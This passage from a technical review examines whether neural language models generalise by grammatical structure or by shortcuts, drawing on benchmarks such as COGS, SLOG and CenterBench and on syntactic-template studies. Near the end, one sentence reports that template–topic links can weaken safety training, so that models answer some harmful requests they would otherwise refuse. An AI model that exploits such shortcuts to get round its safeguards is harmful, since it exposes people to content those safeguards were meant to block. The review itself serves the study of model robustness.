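A model that solves every lexical item and no structural item therefore scores 86%.

### Longer training

Early stopping partly explains the original score of 35%, and it also hid late progress on HANS and on question formation. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, reran the original code without early stopping and got 65%. With early stopping, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 had given a score of 2.5%.

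Further adjustments, mainly to the learning rate and the scale of the word and position vectors, brought the score to 80%. Relative position encoding, which represents how far apart two words are instead of where each is in the sentence, added only one more point. It helped much more on SCAN, a test in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On a version of SCAN whose test outputs are longer than those in training, it raised a standard Transformer's accuracy from 30% to 72%.

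*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) shows that the 81% on COGS combines 95% on the lexical types with 0% on each of the structural types, so the entire improvement was lexical. Longer training had often led Transformers to the hierarchical rule for questions, but those models had been trained to copy statements with a relative clause in the subject. The COGS training sentences have no modified subjects.

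### The format of the answer

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the structural failure to details of the formulas that don't affect meaning. For example, calling the cake x₄₇ instead of x₁ throughout a formula doesn't change its meaning, but the original scoring requires the exact numbers.

The first change to the logical forms was to remove redundant symbols, such as the "x" before each number. This raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on one lexical type, in which a name that the model has seen only in isolation becomes an object. It made no significant difference on the structural types.

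Deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, so the formulas contain position numbers that the model never saw in training. In the original experiments, about 90% of the errors on deeper nesting came from the model ending its answer too soon. Wu and colleagues therefore joined existing training examples into longer ones, with higher position numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best published results, so most of the earlier failures on these sentences had been due to length.

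Modified subjects were harder to fix. Because prepositional phrases occur only in objects, a model trained on COGS never sees a modified noun with a low position number. Wu and colleagues tried several changes to the training data that would break this link:

| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some modified objects moved to the front | 8% | 19% |
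| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 9% | 21% |
| Phrases like "painting the spaceship" added to subjects and objects | 55% | 25% |
| The same phrases, with the label used for prepositional phrases | 89% | 83% |

The changes in the last two rows do more than correct the format. "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" has a modified subject, so it shows the model that subjects can have modifiers. When prepositional phrases also share a label with phrases like "painting the spaceship", the test comes close to lexical generalisation. The changes that only shift positions raised the Transformer's accuracy to about 20%, so the format explains why the score was exactly zero but doesn't explain most of the failure.

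The revised test, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones, includes longer training examples and accepts any consistent numbering. On modified subjects, Transformers still averaged only 4.5% and LSTMs 13.4%. Models did better when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbers. Those numbers had also made the task easier, because a model could copy a word's position instead of keeping track of which participant was which.

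A more drastic simplification removes the numbers altogether. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites work in which this change raised lexical accuracy from near 90% to above 95%, and structural accuracy from near zero to 10%. However, Wu and colleagues point out that the simpler notation loses part of the meaning. Its representation of "A zebra needs to walk" could also mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk.

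### Whether the training data settle the answer

A learner who has seen prepositional phrases only in objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since languages do have rules that treat subjects and objects differently. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compared an easy COGS task with a hard one on which no current model made progress. They argue that the training data support a single generalisation in the easy task, but that in the hard task the data leave the intended generalisation ambiguous or even contradict it.

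*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) accepts that all three structural tasks are unfair in this sense, but defends them as tests of human-like generalisation. The comparison with people is uncertain because children hear some examples of the pattern being tested. Kim and Linzen examined a collection of speech to children and found prepositional phrases in the subjects of 13 statements, compared with more than 100 in objects. The children also heard fragments such as "a disk from a game". It was still an open question whether people would extend the pattern to subjects without any such evidence.

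Given this objection, a score of zero shows that the model's inductive bias favours a narrow rule about objects over a general rule about noun phrases, as in the experiments with ambiguous questions. A Transformer may still be able to represent a modified subject.

### SLOG and a parser with built-in structure

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS to 17 structural types, three of them from the original. To answer some of the objections in advance, its training set includes standalone phrases, such as "the cat on the table", which show that modified nouns need not be objects. For the same reason, its scoring ignores differences in numbering and in the order of a logical form's parts.

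They compared three Transformers with the AM-Parser, a system that represents linguistic structure explicitly. One Transformer started from random weights, and the other two, T5 and LLaMA, were pretrained models from Google and Meta. The AM-Parser predicts a meaning for each word and a tree that determines how those meanings combine, then builds the formula from them. The best Transformer scored 40.6% overall and the AM-Parser 70.8%. The table gives the models' accuracy on prepositional phrases in new positions.

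| Test sentence | From scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

In the last two sentences, "mat" comes between the verb and one of its nouns. Transformers often interpreted "A cat on the mat froze" to mean that the mat froze. This is the nearest-noun rule again, applied to meaning. Some errors also fit a rule that attaches prepositional phrases to whatever noun phrase directly follows the verb. That rule works for the full sentences in the training data.

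The results on nesting complicate the explanation based on length. The models were trained on sentences with up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, then tested on three levels and on five to twelve. At three levels, every model exceeded 90% on prepositional phrases. On centre embedding, however, the Transformer trained from scratch scored zero at three levels, even though it had trained on longer sentences with four.

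Among items with five or more levels of nesting, Li and colleagues separated those whose formulas were no longer than the longest in training. On these, LLaMA scored 46% for prepositional phrases, 40% for clauses of the "Ava said that" type and 0% for centre embedding. All the Transformers scored zero on longer formulas, while the AM-Parser got every item right at any length. Length matters, but it cannot be the only difficulty. The training set had no joined sentences like those of Wu and colleagues, so its long formulas came mostly from particular kinds of nesting. A model could have learned those kinds separately instead of learning how to nest in general.

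The AM-Parser's failures come from the structures its designers built in. It got every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong because the correct tree has crossing branches, which this version of the parser cannot produce. On some other questions, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) reports that a system without trees also achieved high accuracy on the deeper nesting in COGS, though its exact-match accuracy remained low on modified subjects.

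### Words that pretrained models have already met

Pretraining seemed to solve most of the lexical part of COGS. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that even pretraining on other languages or on program code improved generalisation on COGS and SCAN. T5 reached about 83% on COGS.

But "hedgehog" is an ordinary English word, and T5's pretraining text almost certainly contains it as a grammatical object. In 2022 Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky warned that this exposure inflates the scores of pretrained models. When they replaced the critical words with invented ones such as "bahufowu", T5's overall score fell to between 64% and 69%. When they used new tokens, whose vectors had not been used in pretraining, the best score was 32%.

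The two drops have different causes. With invented words, T5 scored roughly 70% to 80% whether the word kept its familiar role or took a new one, so the problem was mostly the strange spelling. With new tokens, it scored 79% in familiar roles but only 37% in new ones, so it could use the word but often failed to transfer it. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed that replacing words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but does not affect models without pretraining.

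The caution about pretrained models in question formation also applies to structure here. LLaMA's 28.9% on subjects like "a cat on a mat" may reflect direct evidence from pretraining. Jabbar and colleagues see pretraining more favourably, as a way to resolve the ambiguity in the COGS data without compromising the test. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can apply what it has learned about English to a new task. Very deep centre embedding is more suitable for testing a model's own bias, because it is so rare in ordinary text.

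### Training on many small grammars

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a much stronger result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In each training episode, a Transformer received a few examples from a new artificial grammar and then had to translate further phrases. One invented word might stand for a red circle, and another might mean "three times". The meanings changed between episodes, so the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them.

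After training, the researchers gave the network new grammars without changing its weights. On one test, it gave the expected answer in roughly 80% of cases, about as often as people did. The researchers also adapted the method to COGS by swapping word meanings between episodes. The error rate on the lexical types was about 1% or less.

The network failed completely on the three structural types, and on SCAN items that require longer outputs. An earlier meta-learning method in Wu and colleagues' comparison similarly scored 88% on lexical items and 0% on structural ones. This fits the design of the COGS episodes, which gave the model practice in using words with new meanings but kept the sentence structures of the original training set. The result shows that a standard Transformer can learn lexical generalisation from suitable practice, but not whether episodes with varied structures would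 teach it structural generalisation.

### Equivalent combinations and module coverage

A test of new combinations can also be too easy. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, then tested them on sequences that had not occurred in training. Some models produced only the final result, while others also wrote out each intermediate result.

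Two sequences F and F′ are composition-equivalent on a set of inputs S if they always give the same result:

F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S

Suppose one module keeps only the vowels in a string and another keeps only the most frequent letter. For "banana", applying them in either order gives "a". For "kitten", taking the most frequent letter first gives "t", and keeping only the vowels then leaves nothing. In the reverse order, the vowels are "i" and "e", and the tie-breaking rule selects "e". Both orders give the same result when the string's most frequent letter is a vowel. On such strings, a model that has learned one order as a single operation can answer correctly for the other without combining the two modules.

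Pruthi and colleagues controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Models that gave only the final result scored close to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent, and between 70% and 80% when all of them did. In another experiment, each module replaced letters according to its own random table, which made equivalent sequences very unlikely. Models that gave only the final result then scored zero even on pairs of modules, while those that wrote out intermediate results were nearly perfect.

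The definition of "equivalent" affects these figures. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on more than 1% of inputs. When they raised the threshold to 50%, accuracy without shared equivalents was 28%, and at 95% it was 84%. This is consistent with the models reusing whole functions they had learned, because a higher threshold leaves closer matches to the test functions in the training set.

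Module coverage is the extent to which modules occur in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. For sequences of k modules, Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch in positions as

D_pos = (1/k) · Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(f at j) · log [P_test(f at j) / P_train(f at j)]

The value is zero if each module f appears at each position j with the same frequency in the training and test sets. If there are two modules and one fills a position in 20% of training sequences but 80% of test sequences, that position contributes 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log ¼, or about 0.83. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, including for models that wrote out intermediate results.

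The modified subjects in COGS resemble an extreme failure of coverage, since no training sentence has a prepositional phrase modifying its subject. The comparison is limited, though, because Pruthi and colleagues studied modules arranged in sequence and leave open how their findings apply to hierarchical structures such as phrases within phrases.

### Larger models

In the original COGS experiments, a Transformer with about five times as many parameters averaged 20%, compared with 35% for the smaller one, although its results varied so much between seeds that the difference means little. Orhan found that larger models did worse when trained from scratch on these small datasets, but gained more from pretraining. On SLOG, LLaMA was clearly better than T5 on modified subjects, but the two were about equal overall.

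Pruthi and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, but only slightly when it did not. They do not claim that this equivalence explains the whole difference, because they could not control the structure of the programs.

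Stronger models have shown the same weakness outside language. *COGITAO* (2025) tests models on sequences of transformations applied to coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on familiar combinations and on changes in the size or number of objects, but their accuracy dropped steeply on new combinations. They did better when the prompt named the transformations, as in "rotate90", than when it used arbitrary codes. Part of the difficulty was working out what each code meant, so these scores do not measure only the ability to combine known operations.

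Florian Redhardt and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). In their experiments, larger networks with more training data learned to handle new combinations if the training tasks covered the components well enough. On this evidence, adding more sentences like those in COGS would not be enough, because they would still lack modified subjects.

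## Nested sentences with implausible content

Transformers handled centre embedding worse than any other kind of nesting on SLOG. Even when a model interprets such a sentence correctly, world knowledge may have helped. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader who ignored the grammar could still guess that the dog did the chasing. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test designed to remove this help. It has 9,720 questions about 360 centre-embedded sentences, half of them plausible and half with the same structure but an implausible meaning.

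### Plausible and implausible pairs

Each level of depth adds one relative clause, up to level 6. With N for nouns and V for verbs, a level 2 sentence has the form

N₁ that N₂ that N₃ V₃ V₂ V₁

so the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, although even a small share of them in the training data affects which rule a model learns, as Qin and colleagues found. The level 2 sentences below are from CenterBench, and removing their innermost clauses gives the level 1 pair.

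| Level | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bicycle that the car bumped fell over. | The bicycle that the airplane whistled at taxied. |
| 2 | The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over. | The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied. |

To make the implausible sentences, the researchers listed typical actions for each noun, then gave each noun an action typical of the next noun in the sentence. Bicycles pedal, trains whistle and airplanes taxi, but here the train pedals, the airplane whistles and the bicycle taxis. A model that matches nouns with likely verbs will therefore get the implausible sentence wrong, while one that relies only on structure should do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences.

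CenterBench asks six questions about every noun. For the car and the airplane at level 2, they are:

| Type | Question about the car | Answer | Answer for the airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What did the car do? | bumped the bicycle | whistled at the bicycle |
| Agent | What hit the car? | the truck | the train |
| Count | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 3 | 3 |
| Nested dependency | What did the entity that was hit do? | bumped the bicycle | whistled at the bicycle |
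| Cause | What series of events led to the car's action? | the truck hitting the car | the train pedaling past the airplane |
| Consequence | What is the consequence of the car's involvement? | the bicycle fell over | the bicycle taxied |

The pairs are not perfectly matched, because they share a template but not their words. Many of the implausible verbs are phrases such as "delivered mail to" or "read rights to". In deep sentences these phrases form long strings that are hard to divide into separate actions, whatever they mean. Some are also doubtful English, as when a lion "echolocated" a skunk. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, and that they could not have found enough suitable verbs to use the same nouns in both versions. Their reply addresses the difference in familiarity but does not address the longer verbs.

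### Accuracy by depth and question type

The researchers tested three models, each with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives accuracy on the action and agent questions, first for plausible sentences and then for implausible ones.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% / 95% | 84% / 67% | 81% / 43% |
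| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 98% | 82% / 54% | 55% / 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% / 95% | 68% / 49% | 46% / 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 100% / 99% | 98% / 93% | 95% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 80% / 88% | 87% / 83% | 79% / 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98% / 99% | 95% / 91% | 90% / 69% |

Without reasoning, the average gap on these questions was 2 points at level 1, 15 at level 2, 21 at level 3 and 31 at level 4. It stayed near 30 at higher levels, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe a gap that grows with every level. They also report median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Averaged over all levels and question types, each model's gap was only 8 to 10 points.

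They conclude that models abandon structure for plausibility as sentences get deeper. A simpler explanation also fits. Suppose a model works out the answer from the structure with probability p, and otherwise guesses by plausibility. Suppose also that the guess is right with probability a in plausible sentences and always wrong in implausible ones. Then:

accuracy on plausible sentences = p + (1 − p)a

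accuracy on implausible sentences = p

gap = (1 − p)a

The gap widens as p falls, even if a stays the same. Claude's scores without reasoning were 87% and 53% at level 4, which gives p = 0.53 and a = 0.72. Its scores at level 6 give p = 0.43 and a = 0.67. On this account, Claude lost track of the structure more often in the deeper sentences, but its guesses were about as good as at level 4. The calculation assumes that p is the same for both kinds of sentence, which is doubtful because the implausible verbs are longer.

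The type of question mattered as much as depth. Without reasoning, average accuracy on action questions fell from 79% on plausible sentences to 51% on implausible ones, and on agent questions it fell from 75% to 60%. The gap was about 9 points for questions about causes, 5 for counting and 2 for nested dependencies.

The small gap for nested dependencies is weak evidence of parsing. Because the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, the answer is nearly always the next verb in the sentence. In "hit bumped fell over", whatever was hit bumped something, and whatever was bumped fell over. A model can follow the linear rule of picking the next verb without linking any verb to its subject.

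On consequence questions the effect reversed, and models answered 15% correctly for plausible sentences and 20% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led models to the wrong conclusion. But even at level 1, where models almost always identified who did what, they scored only 41% to 65% on the cause and consequence questions combined. These questions evidently measure something besides parsing, perhaps including whether a model reports the expected portion of the chain of events.

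### Reasoning traces

Reasoning cut the gap on the action and agent questions at level 6 from 38 points to 3 for Claude and from 22 to 10 for Gemini, but only from 26 to 21 for DeepSeek. The models' written reasoning suggests how plausibility still caused errors.

In one sentence, a bicycle "orbited" an ambulance and the ambulance "cycled around" a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini chose "cycled around" and wrote that this made sense. In another sentence, a police officer photographed a teacher, and the teacher read rights to a mailman. When asked who read rights to the mailman, Gemini gave no answer. The trace points to a parsing error, although Madhusudan and colleagues call this a refusal to report an implausible event. Gemini parsed the sentence as saying that the police officer read rights to the teacher, as police officers do, and then identified nobody who had read them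 to the mailman. Claude answered correctly in 601 tokens, and DeepSeek did so in 3,498 after much hesitation.

The researchers also give an example of overthinking, in which all the reasoning models counted four entities in a sentence instead of the expected three. The sentence mentions a lawyer, a judge, a mayor and "his case", so four is a reasonable answer. Phrases such as "delivered mail" create the same ambiguity in the implausible sentences. This ambiguity may help explain why, on the counting and nested-dependency questions for implausible level 1 sentences, reasoning lowered Claude's score from 95% to 83% and Gemini's from 100% to 80%.

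These are a few selected traces, and a model's written steps need not match the computation that produced its answer.

### Human readers and newer models

People also struggle with deep nesting and rely on plausibility, so the models' results might show only that they read as people do. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of levels 1 to 4. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4 respectively. The volunteers did equally well on both kinds at level 1, better on the plausible sentences at levels 2 and 4, and better on the implausible one at level 3.

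The researchers contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steady decline, but they have too little data to support this. Three people answered six questions about each sentence, so each score is based on 18 answers and has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 18)), even if the answers are independent.

Nobody appears to have published CenterBench results for newer models. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested 31 models on sentences with two levels of embedding, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" GPT-4.1 scored 90%, o3 and GPT-5 scored 98%, and people scored 32%.

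The human participants had a harder task than the models. They saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and then had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence available. The question was also about the innermost clause, whose subject and verb are next to each other. The result shows that strong models can handle two levels of nesting, but it does not show whether implausible content would mislead them at six levels.

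The study also tested the effect of plausibility in sentences without nesting. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that one can ignore every head injury, but people tend to take it to mean the more sensible opposite. On such sentences, people gave the literal answer 28% of the time, o3 64% and GPT-5 83%. Plausibility still misled these newer models, though less often than it misled people.

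### Good-enough processing

One psycholinguistic theory of such human errors, the "good-enough" account, holds that people often interpret a sentence only in as much detail as the task requires. Fernanda Ferreira found in 2003 that listeners sometimes took "The professor bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the professor. People can analyse a sentence fully when they need to, as in proofreading, but rely more on rough interpretation when their memory is under strain.

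Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, compared people with BERT on 7,680 items. The 304 participants read a sentence such as "The ball kicked the boy", which then disappeared, and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% when the sentence had one unrelated clause added, and to 81% when it had two. Plausibility made little difference (88% correct on plausible sentences, 85% on implausible ones). Most errors were false "yes" answers to questions that reused the sentence's words, a pattern that resembles the lexical overlap heuristic.

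BERT's accuracy also fell as clauses were added, from 74% to 68% and then 65%, but its errors were unlike people's. For some items with three nouns, the right answer was "no", such as whether "The boy gave the girl to the apple" means that he gave the apple to the girl. People got 66% of these right, and BERT got 7%. So a similar overall trend is not enough to show that a model takes the same shortcuts as people.

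More recent models also rely more on plausibility when the task is harder. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models do a calculation task while answering questions about sentences. When the right answer was "yes", the added task widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences, mainly by lowering accuracy on the implausible ones. This fits the CenterBench results, where the gap was small for simple sentences and large for deeply nested ones.

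Relying on plausibility is sometimes correct. In "the owner of the dog that was barking", "that was barking" could grammatically describe either the owner or the dog, and a sensible reader chooses the dog. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports that people successfully used plausibility to interpret ambiguous relative clauses like this one, while large language models did not. A listener who hears "The ball kicked the boy" may also be right to suspect that the speaker misspoke.

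In CenterBench, the grammar allows only one interpretation of each sentence, the instructions require exact words from the sentence, and the sentence stays in view. A plausible but wrong answer is therefore an error, even if people make it too. To show that models use structure less than people do, researchers would need to test many more people under the same conditions.

### Comparing sentence meanings in brains and models

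*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised May 2026) examines how models represent whole sentences, rather than what they can work out when asked about one. In this brain-imaging study, thirty people read 108 sentences in a scanner. The sentences came in six sets, and within a set some had nearly the same words in different roles. For example, a cameraman brings equipment to a director in one sentence, and the director brings the cameraman to the equipment in another.

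For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's vectors were, then correlated the two. They did the same with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 500 people. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within the six sets.

| Way of representing a sentence | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
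| Transformer vectors | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of its meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The Transformer figures are averages over five models: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embedding model. These models tended to treat sentences with swapped roles as too similar. In a layer-by-layer analysis of Llama 3, only two early layers showed slightly positive correlations with brain activity.

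The brain data are a doubtful standard for meaning, because people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with them on these pairs. The ratings are more informative, and on them the Transformers were close to the best system, which itself relied on a Transformer, GPT-4, to identify each word's role. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. Fodor and colleagues stress that Transformers can represent who did what to whom. They found that the single vector summarising a sentence gives too much weight to shared words and too little to roles.

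## Sentence patterns that stand in for topics

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in which a model links a sentence pattern to a subject area and answers from that link. This shortcut relies on grammar, whereas the models in the earlier experiments went wrong by following words, word order or plausibility when they should have used grammar. In the paper's main example, a model correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" with "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same parts of speech in the same order but no meaning.

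Another possible explanation for the example is that the model memorised "Paris" and "France" as a pair, which would also lead it to answer "France" to almost any question about Paris. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to put the same pair into a pattern that the model links to another subject and see whether the answer changes.

### What a syntactic template is

The sentence patterns in question are syntactic templates, which Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define as sequences of part-of-speech tags that recur often in a body of text. To extract them, a program labels every word as a determiner, adjective, noun and so on. It then counts all sequences of four to eight labels and keeps the most frequent ones. For example, the template

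determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun

matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

Language models use such templates heavily. About 95% of their summaries of film reviews contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 46% of summaries by people. Of the templates produced by OLMo, a model with public training data, 75% were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of other sequences from its output. OLMo had learned the templates by the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens.

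A template records only part of what linguists call syntax, because it doesn't show how words group into phrases. "She saw the man with the telescope" and "She saw the man with the beard" have identical tags, but "with the telescope" probably describes the seeing and "with the beard" describes the man. A rule based on templates is therefore a linear rule over word classes, and a model can follow it without representing any phrases.

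### One pattern for each relation

Shaib and colleagues treat a training example as a domain d (its subject area), a template t and a pair of entities such as Paris and France. They call a template spuriously predictive when it is much more frequent in one domain than in the data as a whole. Bayes' rule shows what a model could gain from it:

P(d | t) = P(d) · P(t | d) / P(t)

If a template occurs in 2% of all prompts but in 20% of geography prompts, a prompt that uses it is ten times as likely as a randomly chosen prompt to be about geography.

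The researchers built a training set in which this link was as strong as possible. They took entity pairs from TREx, a collection of facts based on Wikipedia, and treated each relation, such as "country", "author" or "genre", as a domain with its own template. The templates described only a general "association", because wording such as "Paris is located in" would have revealed that the answer is a place. They used the resulting 21,606 examples from 17 relations to fine-tune OLMo 2 at three sizes, in both the base version and the "instruct" version, which is further trained to follow instructions.

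The models then had to complete sentences like these, where the expected answer is "France":

| Condition | Test sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
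| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

Every condition except the paraphrase keeps the template. The researchers also tested each condition with templates from other domains. For instance, they put a country pair into the template for genres: "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with …"

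### Accuracy by wording and model size

The table gives the accuracy of the instruct models, first with the domain's own template and then with one from another domain.

| Condition | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Nonsense | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
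| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another domain. The drop was no smaller in larger models, and it was much the same in base models. Accuracy on paraphrases in the familiar domain did rise with model size, from 53% to 84%.

The scores for nonsense do not fit the example about Paris. Nonsense sentences have the same tags as the training sentences, so a model that relied on the tags alone should have scored about 90% on them. All six models scored between 7% and 28%, and they did no better with the domain's own template than with another domain's. The models must have been using something else as well, perhaps small words such as "is" and "a", which the synonym and antonym versions share with the original but the nonsense version lacks. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted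 to well-formed sentences.

Real words such as "purple" and "squeeze" also have their own meanings, which could distract a model. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) separated syntax from meaning in tests of models' internal vectors by using "Jabberwocky" sentences, which contain invented words with normal English endings. The same approach would give a cleaner test here.

The high scores for antonyms are also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues conclude from them that syntax can override meaning, but the two reversals in the sentence about Paris largely cancel out. To "lack a detachment" is roughly to be attached, so "France" remains a reasonable answer.

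Another difficulty is that the neutral wording leaves the template as the main clue to which relation the researchers have in mind. When they put Catalonia into the template for "instance of", the model answered "province", which they counted as an error because the expected answer was "Spain". Yet "province" is a sensible answer to the question this template had stood for throughout training. The experiment shows that models readily learn to associate a wording with a domain, but relying on that association was reasonable given this training set. As with the modified subjects in COGS, the training data do not clearly favour the generalisation that the test rewards.

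### A benchmark for trained models

Nobody outside the company knows which templates a model like GPT-4o saw with which subjects, so Shaib and colleagues designed a procedure that infers this from the model's answers:

1. Collect the prompt templates of a dataset, or extract common ones from its text.
2. Combine every item with every template. Templates with which the model answers the item correctly count as in-domain for that item, and the others count as cross-domain. Leave out items that the model gets right with every template.
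3. Replace the templates with synonym, antonym, nonsense and paraphrase versions, and compare accuracy in-domain and cross-domain.

The pattern of scores is meant to identify the cause. High accuracy in every condition suggests that the model has memorised the pairs. A model that relies on particular words should do well in-domain with synonyms but badly with antonyms and nonsense. A model that relies on the template should do well in-domain with all three but much worse cross-domain.

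Shaib and colleagues applied this to several tasks from FlanV2, a large collection of instructions for training models. The table gives in-domain and cross-domain accuracy on Sentiment140, where models label short messages as positive, negative or neutral.

| Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 85% / 48% | 46% / 33% | 15% / 14% | 59% / 24% |
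| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% / 33% | 67% / 22% | 83% / 56% | 50% / 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 44% | 50% / 44% | 25% / 44% | 88% / 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 50% / 14% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 57% |

On E-SNLI, a set of inference questions, accuracy with synonyms fell by 15 points for OLMo, 31 for GPT-4o mini and 23 for GPT-4o. It fell by only 3 for Llama, and the researchers attribute this smaller drop to memorised pairs. They regard the results for GPT-4o and Llama as speculative, because only OLMo is known to have trained on these datasets. OLMo's scores on Sentiment140 fit a model that relies on particular words better than one that relies on templates, since it did badly with nonsense even in-domain.

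The procedure would also produce a gap without any link between templates and subjects. Suppose that half of all combinations of item and template are easy for a model, which gets them right 90% of the time, and that half are hard, with 30% right. Suppose also that replacing words with synonyms changes nothing. Before any items are left out, accuracy with synonyms is then

in-domain: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

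cross-domain: (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.375

The 37.5-point gap is about the same as OLMo's 37, although the model in this calculation is sensitive only to how clear a prompt is. Researchers could avoid this problem for OLMo by counting templates in its public training data and defining the domains before testing the model.

The samples also seem to have been very small. All of GPT-4o mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each came from eight prompts. A score of 50% would then have a standard error of 18 points.

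This benchmark alters only the instruction, either making it nonsense or changing its meaning. The message and the possible labels stay in the prompt, so a model can infer the task from them. When asked which label would *not* fit a message about a film night, GPT-4o mini answered "positive", the label that did fit. It may have missed the "not", or it may have inferred that the user wanted the usual answer.

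Shaib and colleagues also found that links between sentence patterns and topics can weaken safety training, so that a model answers some harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Reacting to grammar and using it

A model can detect that a sentence is passive, or that it has the form of a typical geography question, without using this to work out what the sentence means. It can therefore respond to syntax and still be using a shortcut, although researchers often describe shortcut learning as a choice between surface cues and syntax. The constituent heuristic in HANS already showed that a model could recognise a clause and still draw the wrong inference from it.

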